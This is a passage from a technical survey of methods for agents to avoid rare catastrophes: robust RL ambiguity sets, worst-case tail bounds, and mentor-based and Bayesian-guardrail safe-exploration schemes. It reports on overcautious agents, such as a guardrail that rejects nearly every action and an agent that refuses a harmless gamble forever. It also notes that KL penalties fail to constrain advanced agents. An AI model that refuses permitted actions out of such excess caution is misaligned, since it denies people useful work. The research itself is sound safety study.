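Later papers have mostly changed the ambiguity set. *ORVIT* (2025) gives a near-optimal algorithm for KL and similar balls without assuming a worthless state. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) bounds the regret when a KL penalty replaces the fixed radius, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) still assumes failure states for total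 variation balls, but not for KL balls. However, its regret bound for KL balls contains a factor that grows exponentially with H, which the paper describes as inevitable. Entropic risk, which has a closely related formula, needed exponentially more data for a similar reason.

These KL balls are defined by KL(Q‖P), so every distribution in them gives zero probability to any transition that never happens in training. Learning would be impossible if such transitions were included. Excluding them is sensible if the real world is a reweighted version of the simulator, but it gives no protection against a state that the simulator can't produce.

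### Worst-case tails

When losses vary continuously, a designer can restrict the shape of the unseen tail. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that the density of the losses is convex beyond some threshold, so it falls ever more gently, without bumps. Normal, lognormal and Pareto densities are all convex far enough out. Near the threshold, where data remain, they estimate the density's height, its slope, and the share of losses beyond the threshold. They then search all convex tails consistent with those three numbers for the one that makes the target probability largest. They prove that the density of this worst tail needs at most three straight segments. It either ends at a finite loss or has a last segment that can stretch out without limit while getting flatter.

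The convex method was tested on 200 draws from a lognormal distribution, none of which fell between 4 and 5. The true probability of that range was 0.21%. A generalized Pareto fit gave a 95% upper bound of 0.11%, which was too low, while the convex method gave 0.88%.

Convexity limits the probability of extreme losses but not their size, so the method can bound a probability or a capped insurance payout, but not an uncapped average loss. Assuming convexity also excludes the gamble in the running example, because its loss of 500 is an isolated spike.

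Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, extend the method to densities that need only decrease, and add constraints estimated from the data beyond the threshold. If the constraints hold jointly with 95% confidence, so does the resulting bound. They keep the shape assumption because without it the worst distribution would put all its probability on a few isolated points. They consider such a distribution unrealistic, but it is the right one for an all-or-nothing disaster.

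Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, start from a fitted extreme value distribution and put a ball around it. The KL ball, which was too small around the empirical distribution, turns out to be too large around a heavy fitted tail. However small its radius, it contains distributions whose tails shrink only logarithmically, so the worst-case CVaR is infinite. They therefore use a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable degree a > 1. Under the worst distribution in this ball, the tail's shape parameter becomes

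a/(a−1) × ξ.

With a = 2, for example, ξ doubles. For 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England, the ordinary fit gave a once-in-a-century daily rainfall of 98.6 mm, with a 95% margin of error of 17.7 mm. The robust estimate from the same records was about 132 mm, above that range's upper limit of 116.3 mm.

The formula preserves the sign of ξ. When ξ is negative, the fitted curve has an upper limit, and no distribution in the ball assigns any probability to values above it. Robust versions of the fits that ruled out the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave would therefore have ruled it out too.

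Wasserstein balls can go beyond such a limit, but they replace the fitted tail with one that the designer has chosen. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, show that for a heavy-tailed fit the highest probability of a loss above x approaches

ε × x^(−s)

as x grows. Here s is the power used in measuring distance, and the fitted tail must be lighter than this. The formula does not contain the fitted ξ. With s = 1, it is essentially the ε/d from the gamble, so the data have no influence on how heavy the worst tail is.

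Kuiper, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization as a Scalable Framework to Characterize Extreme Value Distributions*, extend the approach to several losses at once, such as those on shares that may crash on the same day. They search only among distributions that extreme value theory allows as limits for joint maxima. This keeps the worst case consistent with the theory, but it relies on the theory being a good guide at the available sample sizes.

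### Setting the radius

The reversed KL ball has the clearest rules for choosing a radius. Kuhn and colleagues report that shrinking the radius in proportion to 1/n keeps the confidence level constant and, in large samples, gives the least cautious bound at that level. With a fixed radius, the chance of error falls exponentially as data accumulate, but a radius of 0.006 would still allow a disaster rate of 0.6% after a million plays without a disaster.

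Large-sample rules can also be too optimistic about unseen events. For 95% confidence that an average is not worse than the bound, the usual normal approximation gives a radius of about 1.35/n. After 500 clean plays, that radius would limit the disaster rate to 0.27%. Yet a gamble with that rate would produce 500 clean plays about 26% of the time, so the record is much weaker evidence for the limit than 95% confidence would require. The right radius for a clean record is ln(20)/n, which is more than twice as large.

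Any rule for choosing the radius ε of a Wasserstein ball from data must also assume something about the tail, such as a maximum loss. Every distribution in the ball has an average loss within ε of the observed average, so a radius calculated from data alone and valid for every possible distribution would give a useful upper bound on the average loss. Bahadur and Savage proved that such a bound is impossible.

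Blanchet and Murthy estimate their radius by measuring how far the data depart from the fitted curve, which gave a radius of 0.05 for the rainfall. This captures a poor fit within the range of the data, but the worrying errors are beyond it. They set the degree a from the margin of error for ξ or from expert knowledge. In one test on simulated losses, with a large gap between the moderate and extreme ones, ordinary fits often gave estimates far below the true 99.9% quantile. The robust estimate, which also used outside knowledge that the average loss was finite, stayed above it.

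In a robust decision process, ρ describes how the real world differs from training, so a designer can't estimate it from training data. The designer could try to estimate it by comparing earlier simulators with what happened after deployment, but a few past deployments would provide little evidence about the rare transitions that matter most.

### Is it too cautious?

Critics usually complain that robust methods make agents prepare for distributions nobody believes in. For example, an agent that uses the reversed KL ball must wait as long as the rule of three requires before accepting the running gamble.

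The caution can also become extreme far from the data. Lam and Mottet repeated their lognormal experiment 100 times, with these results:

| Range | True probability | Average bound, convex tail | Bounds that held | Average bound, Pareto fit | Bounds that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.21% | 1.0% | 94% | 0.39% | 62% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.012% | 0.43% | 100% | 0.055% | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.00035% | 0.23% | 100% | 0.010% | 37% |

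For the furthest range, the convex bound was on average about 660 times the true probability. The Pareto fit's bounds averaged about 30 times too high because a few were very large, but 63% of them were too low. Lam and Mottet accept that their method can be too pessimistic. They recommend the Pareto fit when only the order of magnitude is needed, and the worst-case bound when the bound must hold. The Pareto fit is hard to defend for an agent trying to avoid catastrophes, because its bounds fail so often.

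Another reply is to shrink the set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues point out that sets based only on moments always include implausible distributions, whereas balls can shrink as data accumulate. Bai and colleagues reduce the pessimism by adding constraints and by avoiding a low threshold, which would let too many tails fit. Kuiper and colleagues argue that the set's size is very hard to calibrate, so they prefer restrictions that make the answer less sensitive to that size.

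Extra data near the threshold can justify some of this shrinking, but restrictions on the shape of the tail further out exclude distributions that the data could not have ruled out. A convex tail is a fair assumption for rainfall from a single type of storm. But if a second type produces the worst floods, as in Venezuela, the true density may have a bump beyond the threshold, and the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

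## How can an agent act when the probability cannot be estimated?

An agent can sometimes choose sensibly without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It can act on the most pessimistic model of the world it finds plausible, ask someone who knows more, refuse any action that would be dangerous under a plausible theory, or limit what it could lose. Each rule replaces the missing probability with some other assumption and makes the agent pass up some good actions.

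### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that starts with a prior over many world models, each a complete account of how observations and rewards follow from actions. The agent updates the models' probabilities as it gains experience, then lists the models from most to least probable until the list covers more than a share β of the total probability. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected return under any listed model, and the agent follows the policy whose pessimistic value is highest. The list works like an ambiguity set, except that the agent chooses the models in it based on its own beliefs.

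Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses the action whenever the pessimistic value is zero, the lowest possible.

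The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter imagine a copy of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then pays zero reward forever. The truth and the copy predict exactly the same data as long as E has not happened, so no clean record can make the copy less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the copy stays on the list, and any policy that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then either does something else or hands over to the mentor. With w for the truth's prior probability and c for the copy's prior divided by w, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

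1 − (1−β)/(c × w).

Designers do not have to name the event, as long as a computer could check for it within set limits on time and memory. But β has to be very close to 1. If the truth has a prior of 1% and the copy 0.1%, then 95% assurance requires β = 0.99995, and at β = 0.95 the formula gives no guarantee. Letting the mentor act alone for a while helps because the truth gains probability before the agent takes over. If the truth's probability reached 90%, β = 0.9955 would be enough.

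In the theorem, an event is something that an action causes immediately. Playing the running gamble qualifies, but losing 500 does not, because the loss depends on chance after the agent has acted. An agent could lose 500 and then hand over to the mentor without violating the theorem. For the theorem to cover a disaster that happens by chance, E must be defined as the act of taking the risk.

The protection also ends once the mentor has set a precedent. A single play by the mentor refutes the theory that all rewards stop the first time anyone plays the gamble. It doesn't refute the theory that they stop on the 501st play, but a prior that favours simple models gives that theory little weight, so it tends to drop off the list. The agent can then become willing to do familiar things.

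Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

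A simpler safeguard is to penalize an agent for departing from a learned model of a trusted policy, as developers commonly do when they train language models with reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is unreliable for advanced agents when the learned model is a Bayesian predictor. The usual penalty is a KL divergence, which is only log 100, or about 4.6, for an agent that always takes an action to which the model assigns a 1% probability. A model that is unsure about the trusted policy may assign that probability to actions the policy would never take.

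Cohen and Hutter's agent is not yet a practical algorithm. Computing its beliefs is feasible only for very simple sets of models, and the theorems do not limit how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The theorems also assume that the set contains the true world. The set of all computable models would be broad enough to make that assumption harmless, but no computer could evaluate them all.

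An agent can also be too pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. Lowering β makes their agent less cautious, but it also weakens the guarantee.

### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues do without world models. At each step their agent observes an input, such as a camera image, and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who demonstrates one. An action's payoff is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T steps:

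μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Learning theorists usually require only that the average shortfall per step shrink, which is too weak here. An agent that takes a 1 in 1,000 risk at every step falls short by 0.001 per step, but it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe within 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the run gets longer. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

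The agent never observes payoffs, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action for input x′ when the input is actually x changes the payoff by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. A doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should mostly hold for a 3.1 mm spot.

Even with this assumption, no algorithm can avoid catastrophe in every case unless it keeps asking the mentor. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and picks at random which of two actions is safe in each, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. Its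 chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might brake whenever the gap ahead falls below some distance, so that only the distance is unknown. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor questions at random moments, and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the answers. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not demonstrated on a similar input. The random questions limit how often the agent errs, and the other questions limit how dangerous each error can be. Together they bring the total regret towards zero.

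The agent may have to ask a very large number of questions. For inputs with n features, the number grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, a million steps require 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. With ten features, halving the regret bound takes about two million times as many steps.

This model rewards only survival. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds ordinary rewards and actions with lasting effects. In its Heaven or Hell problem, one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Under some theories, an agent in Hell would count as successful because it does as well as anyone could from there. The paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same initial state as the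 agent and chose their own actions.

It proves that the agent's shortfall in total reward, where payoffs are summed instead of multiplied, is at most T+1 times its safety regret. The agent never uses payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. Some of those functions measure how far the agent strays from the states the mentor would have reached, so an agent with low safety regret also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

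The number of questions and the reward shortfall both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is only slightly slower than T when n is large. The method also needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, and ensembles are imperfect. Its designers say it is not ready for practical use, though starting from recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### When the mentor knows no more than the agent

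Most of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has also seen 500 clean plays of the running gamble and therefore takes it, the agent will learn to take it too, and this counts as zero regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application that has no such mentor.

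*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* recommends choosing the mentor to suit the most worrying failure, such as a pilot for flying. This is reasonable advice for surgery or flying, where experts have long records. For a new kind of danger there may be no such expert, and the rule of three limits what a mentor's clean record can show, as it does for the agent's.

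A mentor can still help an agent avoid a danger that the mentor doesn't understand. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who steps in, like the human-trained blocker in the Atari experiments, has to recognize a dangerous plan, while a mentor who demonstrates actions only has to avoid carrying one out, which is likely if the plan is complicated. The protection is weaker against simple mistakes that anyone might make.

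With a somewhat better mentor, the agent can learn more than the mentor's habits. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a regret bound for an agent that can delegate actions to a mentor. If the mentor avoids unsafe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can approach the best possible reward. The result covers a finite number of possible environments, each with a finite number of states.

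### Keeping dangerous theories in play

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. To use this guardrail, the agent has to know how improbable a theory must be before it is safe to ignore.

Suppose the true theory currently has probability P. The next observation is z, to which the true theory gave probability p(z) and the agent's whole set of theories gave a weighted average probability m(z). By Bayes' theorem,

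1/(new P) = (1/P) × m(z)/p(z).

The true theory generates z, so the average of the last factor is Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z), which is at most 1. Therefore 1/P never rises on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the probability were higher, a trader could buy a share priced at 1/P, sell it when the price had multiplied by 1/δ, and make a profit on average. So with probability at least 1−δ, the truth's probability never falls below δ times its prior.

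The agent keeps every theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. This combined probability cannot exceed 1. If α is less than δ times the truth's prior, the truth therefore stays on the list forever with probability at least 1−δ, and for as long as it does,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any listed theory.

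For the running gamble, suppose the agent gives a 99% prior to the theory that the disaster is impossible and 1% to the theory that it strikes once in 1,000 plays. With a 5% error allowance, α has to be just under 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. After n clean trials, the dangerous theory's probability is

0.01 × 0.999^n / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.999^n).

This falls below 0.0005 after about 3,000 trials. Until then the agent must treat the risk as 1 in 1,000, whereas averaging over the two theories would put it at 1 in 100,000 from the start.

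The rule of three gives almost the same number of trials. The prior appears in both the theory's current probability and the threshold, so it nearly cancels, leaving 0.999^n ≈ 0.05. The new bound is therefore no tighter than the old one after a clean record, but it also works for theories in which trials depend on one another or conditions change, and it holds at every step at once.

The agent still has to choose α without knowing the true theory's prior. If the dangerous theory's prior were 0.1%, an agent using the same α would drop that theory after about 700 clean trials, and the guarantee would fall from 95% to 50%.

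Someone also has to play the 3,000 trials. An agent that accepts only risks below 1 in 10,000 refuses the gamble from the start, so it never collects the evidence that could show the risk is below that limit. Unless a mentor or someone else plays, the agent will refuse even a harmless gamble forever.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. The agent had to learn which features earned rewards, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the risk over all theories.

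The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 1 in 20,000. The guarantee therefore applies where the guardrail is most restrictive. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor's demonstrations of harmless behaviour might reduce it.

### If the true theory is missing

The bound fails if the agent gives the true theory a prior of zero. When observations are independent, such an agent comes to believe whichever available theories are closest to the truth in relative entropy. Those theories may still be very wrong about the probability of a rare disaster, because relative entropy is the same as excess log loss, and errors about rare events add very little to it.

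A broader prior helps, but it makes the calculation harder and divides the agent's belief among more theories, so α has to be smaller. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly. They leave the necessary bounds to future work. Conservative Bayesian inference similarly avoids a complete prior, but it still requires a defensible starting belief.

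*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that predicts harm without pursuing goals of its own. Its safety theorem uses the best beliefs available from the data as the standard rather than the truth, and the paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds if it stayed silent. It compares the two because doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when a driverless car stops on a motorway. When the system stays silent, a safe fallback policy can take over, but someone still has to design that policy.

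### Limiting what the agent can lose

A cap on losses reduces the amount of evidence an agent needs. With a loss of 500, the agent needs about 2,500 clean plays to show that the running gamble beats the sure gain. If a contract or a physical barrier limits the loss to 50, the acceptable disaster rate rises tenfold, to about 1.2%, and the agent needs only about 250 clean plays, or about 300 if the cap costs 0.1 per play.

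The cap on losses has to hold during the disaster. An order to sell a share at 50 does not cap the loss if the price jumps from 80 to 20, and an insurer may fail in the same crash as its customers. A limit on each play also does not limit the total loss. If a thousand copies of an agent, each with a limit of 50, all fail for the same reason, they can lose 50,000 in total.

Reversible trials let an agent learn from a failure and continue. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested three methods for robots that learn without anyone resetting them. Nearly every run ended with the robot permanently trapped in the most irreversible version of the task, but none did in a version with identical geometry and reversible mistakes. Irreversibility therefore caused the failures, not the difficulty of the obstacles.

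An agent that can practise where its mistakes can be undone may see enough failures to estimate their frequency, provided failures are equally common when the stakes are real. It also has to know which actions it can undo. Plaut and colleagues describe earlier work that infers this from the order of events: if one state always comes before another, the change from the first to the second probably can't be undone. The method has no formal regret guarantee and could easily give wrong answers when the record is short.

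### Knowledge from outside the record

Some methods give the agent an exact list of the actions that cause catastrophe, or one policy that is known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter object that nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment. An incomplete list still helps because it gives each listed hazard some prior probability before it has ever happened. The list can also include the actions that lead to each hazard. A robust agent needs to know these actions before it will prefer the safe option to the gamble.

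A causal model can replace even more data by breaking a disaster into parts. Suppose a crash requires three faults at once. About 408 clean trials for each fault, or 1,224 in total, give 95% confidence that every fault has a rate below 1 in 100. If the faults are independent, the crash rate is then below one in a million. Showing that directly would take about three million clean trials. But if the faults share a cause, such as icy weather, the crash rate could be close to 1 in 100.

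Much of what people know about causes is in text, which mixes facts with errors and opinions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would train their system on records of who claimed what, and have it judge separately whether each claim is true. A fact that explains many people's reports should then become more probable. In principle, an agent could learn about a danger this way from other people's accidents, but they only argue for the approach in their 2026 paper and do not test it.
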